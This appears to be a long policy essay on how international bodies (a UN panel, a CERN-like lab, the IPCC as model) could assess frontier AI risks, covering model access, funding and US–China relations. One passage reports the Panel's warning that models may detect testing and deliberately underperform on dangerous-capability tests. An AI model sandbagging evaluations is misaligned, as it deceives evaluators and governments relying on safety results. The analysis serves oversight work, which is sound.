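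Evidence about AI also goes out of date much faster than evidence about the climate. A measurement of the air from 1990 still helps scientists work out how the climate has changed. The UN Panel cites CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent has to reproduce a known flaw in real software. The best success rate rose from 22.6 per cent to 83.1 per cent in about a year, so a careful study of the earlier models could have been a poor guide to the current ones by the time it passed peer review. The same problem affects the Panel's own evidence. The Panel reports that AI agents outperform human researchers on engineering tasks of up to two hours and do worse than them on eight-hour tasks, but it warns that models have improved since those tests, so the results show only the minimum that current models can do.

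### What the UN Panel could establish

According to the UN Panel, AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. Some laws require them to disclose information, but government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent specialists assess to a common standard. It concludes that assurance of safety in AI "largely depends on developer goodwill".

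Several companies restrict models that they consider too dangerous, but they set the thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them. When a company announces that a model is too dangerous for general release, it is therefore hard to tell whether the company is being careful or seeking publicity.

More disclosure would only partly help, because the tests are immature. Models now get almost perfect scores on a growing number of benchmarks, so those benchmarks can't distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. A model may also have memorised the answers during training. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and the Panel warns that such a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, whether or not someone instructed it to.

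AI agents are even harder to test. The Panel thinks evaluators should examine the whole system that people use, including its tools and surroundings. But realistic test environments cost far more to build than a set of test questions, and few organisations have paid for them.

The Panel's sources show how young the field is. Of the 17 cited in its section on measuring AI, ten are listed as preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review, and only four appeared in journals or at peer-reviewed conferences. For its remark about goodwill, the Panel relies on Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio also co-chairs the Panel and Ravindran is a member, so a government that finds the same point in both reports does not have two independent confirmations of it.

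On cyberattacks, the Panel had to use evidence from interested parties. It describes an AI model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Its sources for this and similar discoveries are an announcement by Anthropic, which made the model, and an article by Mozilla, which used the model to look for flaws in its Firefox browser. Mozilla's evidence is useful because it could count its own security fixes, which rose from between 20 and 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. An assessment body cannot borrow the model and repeat the test, so it can only pass on such claims and say where they came from.

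The health ministry that wants to know about pathogens would learn from the Panel's report that AI is gradually reducing the expertise someone needs to develop and deploy a bioengineered agent, and that scientists poorly understand how large this risk is and when it could lead to a pandemic. That is an honest summary, but it would not help the ministry decide what to do about a particular model. The report is preliminary and also has to cover schools, farming, jobs and human rights. A later brief on pathogens could go deeper, but it could only include results from trials that someone had already run.

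The Panel calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments can either act now on poor evidence or wait for good evidence that may come too late to act on.

### Who can examine a frontier model

The fullest public account of a new model usually comes from the company that made it. When a company releases an important model, it often publishes a "system card" that describes the tests it ran and what it found. System cards can be long and candid. But the company chooses the tests, and two companies may measure the same danger differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

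METR, an American non-profit organisation, measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. The UN Panel uses METR's figures to show how quickly AI is improving. METR can run many tests on models that anyone can pay to use, but it needs a company's agreement to see an unreleased model or internal information, and the company may impose conditions. METR disclosed that it had assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. Readers could not know what, if anything, had been left out as a result.

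The British AI Security Institute has had more regular access to AI models than most outsiders. Under voluntary agreements, companies let it test models before release, when they can still improve the safeguards.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same. Embedded evaluators could watch a model being developed and compare what the company publishes with what its staff know. How useful they are to an assessment panel will depend on who pays them and whether they can publish without the company's permission. The companies made these promises voluntarily and could withdraw them.

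### How Britain lost early access and regained it

A company's agreement may not be enough if its government objects. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. The British institute had not tested it, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left it out of pre-release evaluations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access to the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

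Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed American official said the White House wanted to ensure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. That concern is reasonable for models that are good at finding software flaws, but the request meant Britain's testers had to wait for another government to finish its tests.

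On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that British ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. It is therefore unclear how many models it missed. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, another Bloomberg report, describes the announcement as a reversal of American policy. Narayan partly credited a summit with King Charles III that had brought ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

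Britain is a close American ally, and its institute is the best-funded of its kind. If that institute can lose early access to models after a change of policy in Washington, an international body's access is unlikely to be more secure. The UN Panel has members from China and Russia, and American officials would presumably be more reluctant to let such a body see an unreleased model.

Business Standard reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A similar rule, if applied to an international laboratory, would bar most of its staff from using such models, even if the laboratory were in California.

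### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron, the French president, convened about 50 politicians, company executives, researchers and others, many of them by video, to discuss AI safety. The meeting led to a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose signatories affirm a "common responsibility" for building advanced AI that is safe and widely available.

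ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that governments, developers and researchers promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, building on the work of the international network of institutes. Evaluators would focus particularly on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and loss of control over AI systems. The signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to tell the public about known risks. Governments plan to set up confidential channels for employees to report serious risks without fear of retaliation.

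Executives from seven companies took part in the meeting, but ten companies signed. The list in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) comes from the Canadian prime minister's office. It includes Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese company. The signatory governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, Japan and the US Treasury secretary took part but are not on the list, which remains open to others.

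The repository could be very useful to an assessment panel, which now has to gather results from system cards, institutes' websites and preprints, then work out whether any two measured the same thing. However, Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties for companies that break their promises.

A lot also depends on who decides what counts as "sensitive". Detailed evidence that a model helps amateurs make a pathogen is among the most sensitive test results, so the health ministry might search the repository and find how often the model gives bad advice about plagiarism, but nothing about pathogens. One solution would be to publish the conclusion and let a few members of the assessment panel check the details in private. Other scientists would then have to trust those members, whereas readers of an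 IPCC report can usually look up the papers themselves.

### Would a laboratory fill the gap?

One response is that an international body should produce its own evidence instead of waiting for it. If nobody has run a proper trial of whether AI helps amateurs with laboratory work, the body could hire biologists and run one in its own laboratory.

Even with 300 staff and 5,000 chips, the laboratory could not examine an unreleased model unless its developer agreed, and perhaps the American government too. It could pay to use a released model like any other customer, but the model's safeguards would probably block the most dangerous questions, and the developer could close the account. The researchers would learn something about the safeguards but much less about what the model could do if someone got past them. The Panel similarly says that outsiders can check some interpretability methods on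 a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access than customers have.

Others conclude that governments should create a right of access before they build anything. The law would oblige developers to admit qualified evaluators, much as it obliges drug companies to give regulators their trial data. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already demand access to a general-purpose model on the European market to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. A company can avoid this only by giving up its European customers. But the power is much less useful for models not yet released in Europe, which are the kind the British institute most wants to see.

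A right of access would not produce evidence by itself either. The UN Panel finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. They could have the legal right to examine a model but nobody qualified to do it. The pathogen trial might also still not happen because no one had paid for it.

I would therefore treat access as the more urgent need for closed models, but not as a substitute for researchers.

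### What anyone can already study

Both arguments look weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Examples include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, France's Mistral models, and China's Qwen and DeepSeek. Researchers do not need permission from the company or its government to test a copy they already have. They can study its internal workings, remove its safeguards to see what it can do without them, and repeat the test years later on the same model. Open-weight models are AI's closest equivalent to the atmosphere, which scientists could study without Exxon's help. The national institutes used open-weight models in their early joint exercises.

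Open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. That is a short delay for an experiment that takes a year. If negotiating access to a closed model would take more than four months, waiting for an equally capable open-weight model would be faster. Using an open-weight model would also let other scientists check the result.

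This work also doesn't require a laboratory on CERN's scale. A two-terabyte model, with a trillion weights, needs at least 11 chips with 190 gigabytes of memory each. Two servers with eight chips each would hold it with some memory to spare. At $3 an hour per chip, they would cost about $420,000 a year. That is a lot for a university department, but a national institute could afford it, as could the small technical unit of a panel that commissions experiments. Staff and volunteers for a long trial would probably cost more than the chips.

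Open-weight models provide only part of the evidence. Epoch AI's four months is a general estimate, and the gap in a particular dangerous ability could be larger or smaller. Most developers of these models don't release the training data, so researchers can adapt a model but can't reproduce it to find out why it learned something dangerous. Fully open projects are rare, though the BigScience consortium produced an early one, BLOOM, in 2022. Studying a downloaded model also won't show how people use a competitor's closed model, whether that company's safeguards work, or what went wrong in its internal tests. If companies stopped releasing the weights of their best models, the gap would grow.

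A more serious problem is that nobody can recall an open-weight model. If the trial found that such a model helped amateurs make a pathogen, the health ministry could prepare, such as by asking for stricter checks on firms that sell synthetic DNA, but copies of the model would already be all over the world. With a closed model, the company could still withdraw the model or strengthen its safeguards.

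An international body could therefore run its long experiments on open-weight models and use them to find out which short tests best predict whether a model gives an amateur practical help. Evaluators with access to a closed model could then run those tests before its release. They would need to keep checking that the tests still worked on newer models, but they might need access to each model for only a few days.

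## Which states and companies would join, pay and share?

An international body needs permission for even a few days' access to a closed model, and it can get that permission only from companies and governments that choose to deal with it. They usually cooperate only in part. A state can join without contributing money, fund the body but stay outside it, or join and then ignore the findings.

### Name, money, models and acceptance

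Frazier's term "buy-in" covers four kinds of support: joining the body, funding it, sharing data and AI models with it, and accepting its findings. Governments may give an existing body some of these and not others. Most of the IPCC's member governments pay it nothing. The United States has never joined CERN, but it helped pay for the Large Hadron Collider, and Americans are one of the largest groups of physicists who use it.

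A laboratory mainly needs money and access to AI models. A dozen committed governments could start one, as twelve did with CERN, and everyone else could read its papers without joining. It would struggle if a country that paid a fifth of the budget left, or if no company let it examine a recent model.

An assessment body can manage with little money and mostly published data, but it needs as many governments as possible to join and accept its account of the evidence, because its purpose is to give them a shared one. If the governments best placed to act on that account stay out, even an excellent report may change very little.

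The same country might therefore suit one body and not the other. Suppose the health ministry's question concerns a model made by an American company. A laboratory would need the company to provide the model, but could take funding from anyone. A panel could work without the model or that funding, but it would badly want the American government to accept its conclusion, since that government could make the company fix any problem.

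### Who pays

CERN charges its members according to their national income, averaged over several years, and its Council recalculates the shares as economies grow or shrink. Germany now pays the most, about a fifth of the total. The 300-person laboratory described earlier would cost $220 million a year. On CERN's scale, Germany would pay about $44 million of that and a country with a 1 per cent share would pay $2.2 million, both small sums for a science ministry.

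Finance ministries also want to know what their country will get for its money. CERN generally gives a contract to the cheapest bidder that meets the specification, so a country can easily pay in more than its firms earn. CERN reduces this imbalance slightly by letting firms from countries with few contracts match the lowest bid. The European Space Agency goes much further and aims to give each country's industry work roughly in proportion to what the country paid. That makes the agency easier to defend in a national parliament, but it sometimes has to choose a supplier by nationality. CERN's members have mostly accepted that they are paying for physics research, although Spain left in 1969, partly because of the cost, and didn't rejoin until 1983.

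An AI laboratory would struggle to offer its members a guaranteed return, even if they insisted on one. About 60 per cent of that $220 million would go on renting chips, and most countries have no company that designs or makes them. The members could still argue about where to put the computers, since a data centre brings some jobs and considerable prestige.

Governments choose whether, when and how much to pay into the IPCC's trust fund. The two UN agencies that founded the panel help with the secretariat, and the authors' employers in effect donate their time. One government can therefore do serious damage to the budget by withdrawing, but others can easily replace the money. An American cut in 2017 removed nearly half the operating budget. At that year's UN climate conference, Emmanuel Macron promised that the panel would not be short of a single euro, and Britain doubled its contribution.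 The IPCC published its special report on 1.5°C of warming on schedule the following year. Replacing a large contributor to CERN would be harder, because if Germany stopped paying, the other members would have to find roughly a quarter of a billion Swiss francs every year.

In 2017 the American government stopped funding the IPCC but kept its seat, and its delegates helped approve the 1.5°C summary. On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to leave 66 bodies, printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) counts 31 UN entities and 35 others. The list includes the IPCC and the UN climate treaty, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State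 Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* explains that withdrawal from UN bodies means an end to participation or funding.

American scientists can still write for the IPCC. In 2025 a group of American universities and scientific societies organised nominations through an observer organisation, because their government no longer did so. An AI panel could keep its American authors the same way. But the American government's absence would weaken an AI panel more than it weakens the IPCC, because most leading AI companies are American and their government can restrict who sees their models.

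### When a rich country goes alone

A rich country may also refuse to share because it thinks it can win alone. The United States thought this about particle physics in the 1980s, after physicists at CERN had made some of the decade's most important discoveries. In 1987 President Reagan approved the Superconducting Super Collider, an 87-kilometre ring to be built under Texas, with nearly three times the collision energy planned for CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

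The United States chose the design and site of the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator, before looking for partners. It hoped other countries would pay about a fifth of the cost. Japan was the main hope but never committed, perhaps because it would have been paying for a machine meant to restore American leadership. The estimated cost more than doubled, to over $11 billion. The House voted to end the project in 1992 and the Senate rescued it, but Congress cancelled it in October 1993. By then the government had spent about $2 billion and bored some 23 kilometres of tunnel.

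International partners make a project harder for one legislature to cancel, though they often complicate it and don't make it cheaper to run. The International Space Station had become very expensive by June 1993, when a proposal to cancel it failed in the House by one vote. Europe, Japan and Canada were already partners, and the Clinton administration brought in Russia later that year. These partnerships gave Congress diplomatic reasons to keep paying for the station.

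In 1997 the United States agreed to contribute $531 million to the Large Hadron Collider and its detectors. This gave American physicists a collider to work on, although it was built abroad by CERN, where their government had no vote.

The United States has better reasons to go alone in AI. It has most of the world's computing capacity, and private companies are paying for the race, so Congress can't end it by withholding money. Public research on the risks is more vulnerable because it has few wealthy backers outside government, and a hostile Congress could quickly cancel it. That gives American scientists a reason to want foreign partners, but it may not persuade a White House that wants to keep the country's lead.

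### Do the members have to be friends?

Frazier doubts that a CERN for AI would work, partly because CERN's founders were neighbours with similar values. But CERN also worked with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. In 1967 it agreed with the Soviet authorities to run experiments at Serpukhov, south of Moscow, where Soviet physicists were finishing what was then the world's most powerful accelerator. CERN supplied equipment for extracting and sorting the particles, and its physicists got time on the machine. The work continued after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia the next year. The Soviet Union never became a member of CERN, so the two sides only had to agree on particular experiments.

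This kind of arrangement lasted, with interruptions and new agreements, until Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status within weeks and let the cooperation agreement expire on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their access. Russians who worked for institutes in other countries could stay, and CERN kept its separate agreement with an intergovernmental physics institute at Dubna, near Moscow. The members, some of whom were sending weapons to Ukraine, acted because they no longer wanted to be seen cooperating with the Russian state, not because anyone had accused the physicists of stealing.

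SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan, is a harder case for Frazier. It produces intense beams of X-rays and other light, which researchers use to study proteins, materials and archaeological remains. Its founders modelled much of its structure on CERN, and it began under the auspices of UNESCO. Its members include Israel, Iran, Pakistan, Egypt, the Palestinian Authority, Turkey and Cyprus, even though Iran and Pakistan don't recognise Israel and Turkey doesn't recognise Cyprus. In 2010 assassins killed two Iranian physicists who had been involved with the laboratory. It still opened in 2017, about twenty years after scientists first proposed it.

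SESAME took a long time to build, as much because its members were poor as because they were enemies. Germany gave it parts of an old machine from Berlin, the European Union paid for new magnets, and sanctions made it difficult for Iran to pay its share. SESAME suggests that governments can share a laboratory with hostile countries if the equipment is too expensive for any of them to buy alone and the research gives nobody a military advantage. The X-ray beam can also be used only in the building, so Israel does not have to worry about Iran taking it away.

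### Why AI is harder to share

An AI laboratory would fail both of those last tests. A visitor could copy a model's weights onto a portable drive. The findings may also be dual-use. A good test of whether a model can break into a power station's computers would also show a military programmer whether his own model is improving.

But the danger varies a lot with the kind of research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks for work that the United States and China could safely do together. It considers four dangers: joint research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal national secrets unrelated to AI, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. It then assesses four areas of research against these dangers.

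The first area is verification, meaning technical ways to check claims about an AI system or a data centre, such as how much computation a developer used to train a model. Checking a claim a developer has already made usually teaches a rival little about how to build a better model. Similarly, the 1992 Open Skies Treaty let members fly over each other's territory, but only with approved sensors of a set resolution. Visiting inspectors might still learn about a data centre's hardware and security. A rival that helps to design a method might also hide a flaw in it so that it could cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

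Protocols, the written procedures and standards for developing AI, look safer still, since the parties mostly write down what they all know. Examples include a common definition of an AI incident and general standards for protecting weights. Bucknall and colleagues also count joint literature reviews as protocols, and cite Bengio's report and the plan for a UN scientific panel. Their main worry about protocols is that governments and companies may use the negotiations to promote their own interests, and the science may suffer.

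Infrastructure is harder to share. Evaluation software poses little risk, and institutes already use each other's. But a shared computing centre could be used to train a dangerous model as easily as to study one, and a partner might tamper with it. Bucknall and colleagues do see one advantage, which is that rivals using the same machines would find it easier to notice each other making rapid progress.

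Some evaluations are also safer than others for rivals to work on together. They could fairly safely study why benchmarks are unreliable, or test models for bias and false statements. Tests of cyberattacks or biological weapons may require secret knowledge. Even a technique for getting the best performance out of a model during a test can be valuable. Researchers found that models solved many problems better if told to "think step by step", and developers later built the idea into their products.

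Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols the easier areas, though they don't advise against trying the other two. They rely on argument rather than measurement, and weigh the risks without estimating the benefits. Bengio, a co-author, also chairs one of the reviews the paper cites. Still, the reasoning is easy to check, and it favours the assessment model, because reviewing published research falls into one of the easier areas. A laboratory that shares computers and tests dangerous abilities would fall into both of the harder ones.

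This doesn't rule out the pathogen trial. American and Chinese scientists could agree on how to run it, including the number of volunteers, the harmless organism and how to score the volunteers' work. Each country could then run it at home on its own models and announce only whether a model had passed an agreed level. Either government could lie about the result. Research on verification might eventually help, because one of its aims is an audit whose results outsiders can confirm.

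### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to

American and Chinese scientists already work together a good deal. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the United States' most frequent partner on AI safety papers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign authors. Their governments have done much less together. They held one dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control.

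Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to restart talks on AI through what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also plan a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

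Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report incidents. The two governments must then agree how serious an incident has to be before one tells the other. He expects them to need some technical staff, perhaps in their existing AI safety institutes. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to give much away.

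Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific economic summit. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent said beforehand that the two sides would advance the dialogue there and share good practices for testing advanced models. The next day he announced that the two leaders had agreed on a wider version of the Biden–Xi promise, under which humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

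Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of what they would be or when negotiations would start. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, calls this a significant change for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

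Shared testing practices and incident warnings are close to what Bucknall and colleagues would call protocols, so the governments seem to have started with one of the easier areas. Neither has offered the other money, models or a place in its laboratories. Trump said on the same day that he wanted China to get only older American chips, and that he could accept China getting none. A computing centre open to researchers from both countries would let Chinese scientists use the chips that American export controls are meant to deny them.

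The two governments also want different kinds of institution. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and his government voted in the General Assembly against appointing the UN Panel's members. China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China would probably endorse an assessment body at the UN and contribute some scientists. The American government seems more likely to deal with China directly, or to work through a small group such as the network of institutes, where it is still a member.

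A private deal between the United States and China would be valuable if it prevented a disaster. It would be much less useful to other countries' health ministries, which might never hear what American and Chinese testers had told each other about pathogens.

### What companies might contribute

Companies have been more willing to sign pledges than to contribute anything else. Six of them signed the White House accord in September and ten signed the Paris declaration in November. Bucknall and colleagues mention a Chinese equivalent from 2024, a set of safety commitments that a government-run think tank published and 17 companies signed. These promises are useful if a later agreement builds on them, but signing requires very little of a company.

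Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could easily afford the $220 million laboratory, which would cost about 0.03 per cent of what they together planned to invest in 2026. But a company that gives voluntarily can stop, and everyone at the laboratory will know it. Governments could avoid this by charging every large developer a fee set by law, perhaps in proportion to the computation it uses for training, so that a company could not stop paying because it disliked a finding.

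Models are the hardest thing for the body to get, partly because companies compete. A company that lets outsiders publish its model's failures may look worse than a rival that gives outsiders no access. The company might agree more readily if its rival had to do the same. The body could therefore invite several companies to submit comparable models, run the same tests on all of them and publish the results on the same day. The leading company would still have the most secrets to lose, and a company with weak safeguards would have good reason to decline. But a refusal would be public, so insurers and government buyers could take it into account.

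A company's refusal to accept a finding may be less of a problem than a government's. The company can dispute the finding in public and still quietly fix the fault, and the ministry only needs the fault fixed.

### A coalition without either leader

If the United States and China won't join, other countries could start on their own. The blueprint that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025 is the most developed plan for such a coalition, although the coalition it describes is meant to build competitive models. Members would run a few core sites, fewer than one per country, and connect them to data centres elsewhere. Countries could contribute money, computers, data or people.

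Under the plan, members would contribute in proportion to their means, as at CERN. But their access to the models and their right to license them could depend on how much they had contributed, a link that CERN's founders avoided. This is sensible for a project that has a product to divide, but it would be perverse in a body that studied risks, because the countries that paid least would learn least about dangers that affected them too.

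The coalition would start far behind in computing power. According to October 2025 data in the blueprint, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips for AI, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 group of large democracies had only 79,000 between them. The cost of a leading training run might rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. According to the blueprint, such estimates are unreliable, and clever methods might partly make up for the shortage of chips.

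The blueprint also slightly overstates its case on talent. It finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. A Canadian who has spent fifteen years at Google in California counts towards the 87. The blueprint aims to bring such people home with good salaries and a project they believe in. Some would surely come, but the figure shows only how many might have a reason to consider it.

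The coalition is much better equipped for risk research. The laboratory costed earlier would need 5,000 chips, and Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany that the coalition already owns, has 24,000. The laboratory could therefore run on about a fifth of Jupiter, if the scientists who now use it could spare that much. One training run for a leading model in 2028 would cost as much as the laboratory would spend in thirty years.

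The United States could still limit the coalition's access to computing power. The blueprint assumes that members can keep buying advanced chips, most of which American companies sell. In his remarks after Shenzhen, Trump said that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he does this, a coalition that planned to rent computers from those companies would have to buy and run its own. This would affect a risk laboratory less than a model builder, because the chips already in Europe would meet the laboratory's needs for several years.

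A body without either leading state could use this to run the pathogen trial on open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and to test how well safeguards work in languages that American companies neglect. Its members could act on the results without anyone's permission. If the European Commission used its powers under the AI Act to examine models sold in Europe, the laboratory could supply some of the experts.

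The body would know much less about the newest closed models before their release, when a warning is most useful. It might also lose its supply of strong open-weight models to study. According to the blueprint, security agencies will press companies to stop releasing the weights of their strongest models once those models become dangerous enough.

The American government or a Chinese company might ignore the body's findings, so the founders would do well to let scientists from both countries visit as individuals, as far as their governments allow, and to write terms on which either state could join late. CERN accepted $531 million from the United States in 1997, although the country was not a member.

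## Who should control the findings, and how fast can they appear?

Governments that help shape a scientific body's findings will have a harder time dismissing them later, but they can also delay the findings or weaken them. Scientists who write without government involvement can publish sooner and more bluntly, but a government that had no part in the work can ignore their findings.

The IPCC gives governments the most control over its findings. The chair decides the text of the International AI Safety Report, and 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly decide the text of the UN Panel's reports.

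### Where the IPCC loses time

The IPCC's approval sessions are exhausting, but they last only a week or two. The earlier steps take up most of the six or seven years between assessments. For the physical science volume of the Sixth Assessment, authors could use papers that journals had accepted by 31 January 2021, and the IPCC published the volume on 9 August. The most recent papers it covered had therefore been accepted just over six months earlier, and any accepted after the cutoff had to wait for the Seventh Assessment.

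The average wait between a finding's appearance and its coverage in a report depends mainly on how often the body reports. If new findings appear at a steady rate, a report comes out every C months, and its authors stop reading new research g months before publication, the average wait is C/2 + g months. A cycle of six and a half years with a six-month gap gives 39 + 6, or 45 months. An annual report with a two-month gap gives eight months, or eleven if governments need three more months to read and approve the draft.

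In theory, line-by-line approval could fit an annual report. But sending delegates every year would be a heavy burden on small countries, and governments would have to reach agreement every time.

Lately governments have found it harder to agree on the IPCC's timetable than on its text. They began planning the Seventh Assessment in Istanbul in January 2024. By October 2025 they had met again in Sofia, Hangzhou and Lima, and still had not settled when the three main volumes should appear. The European Union and many small island states wanted them by 2028, when governments are due to complete their second review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Countries including India, China and Saudi Arabia objected that a rushed schedule would leave scientists and officials from developing countries too little time to contribute.

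That is a fair point, because few governments manage to comment on the drafts even now. A late report would also suit any country that wanted the review to go ahead without its findings. More than 600 authors met near Paris in December 2025 and started work anyway. An AI body could avoid this kind of dispute by fixing its publication dates in its founding rules, so that governments could argue about the text but not postpone it.

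### Does approval weaken the text?

Governments clearly damaged the IPCC's summary on ways to limit climate change when they approved it in Berlin in April 2014. The draft had figures that grouped countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had grown. Some governments feared that others would use these figures against them in treaty negotiations, and the figures were cut during the session. They stayed in the full report, and several authors complained in the journal *Science* about the cuts. Governments would probably also cut a table showing which countries' AI models gave amateurs the most help with pathogens. A health ministry could then find the table only by reading the full chapter.

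Cuts like this don't seem typical. In 2016 Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts of IPCC summaries and found that governments' reviews generally made the text longer, often because authors added examples or context. Longer text isn't necessarily weaker, but busy ministers may read less of it.

Scientists can also be too cautious without pressure from governments. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint. They pointed to past projections, including some of the IPCC's, that had turned out too low. Pouget and colleagues mention a different accusation, that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. These causes are hard to separate, because an author who expects delegates to object to a sentence may soften it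 before they see it. But if Brysse and colleagues are right, an AI panel could understate a danger even if governments didn't have to approve its findings.

The best evidence for approval is what governments did later. In 2018, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States refused to "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. Three years later, in Glasgow, all four joined a decision that repeated one of the report's main figures, that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall 45 per cent below their 2010 level by 2030. The United States had changed presidents by then, but the other three had had no comparable change of government. They would have struggled to dispute a figure that their own delegates had approved.

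But a finding can bind a government even if governments have not approved it line by line. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court relied on a range of 25 to 40 per cent for developed countries from the IPCC's 2007 assessment. That range appeared in a chapter and a technical summary, which governments accept as a whole. Governments had since repeated the range in climate negotiations, which strengthened the case for relying on it.

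### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned this report at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, to give them a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI. The report reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong, and how well developers can test for the dangers and reduce them.

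Bengio chose a team of writers, and about 30 countries, the EU and the UN named representatives to an advisory panel. The representatives can comment on drafts and record a dissent, as Ireland's did. They can't delete a sentence, because the British government gave Bengio, as chair, full editorial control, according to Pouget and colleagues. Pouget and colleagues also note that the first report had no way to use companies' private data.

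The interim version appeared on 17 May 2024, the first full edition on 29 January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026. AI changes a lot in a year, so Bengio's team also published two shorter "key updates", on 15 October and 25 November 2025. The October update dealt mainly with new capabilities and their risks, and the November update with safeguards.

Bengio could make late additions because the report did not have to go through an approval session. The first edition's cutoff for new evidence was 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later, OpenAI announced test results showing that its o3 model was much better than its predecessors at difficult reasoning problems. Bengio added a note about o3 to the front of the report, and readers saw it 40 days after the announcement. At the IPCC, governments would have had to approve such a note if it changed the summary.

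Other findings took longer to appear. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with only basic technical training to make biological and similar weapons. Other developers soon took comparable precautions. The first key update covered these decisions 146 days after Anthropic's announcement, and the second full edition did so 257 days after it.

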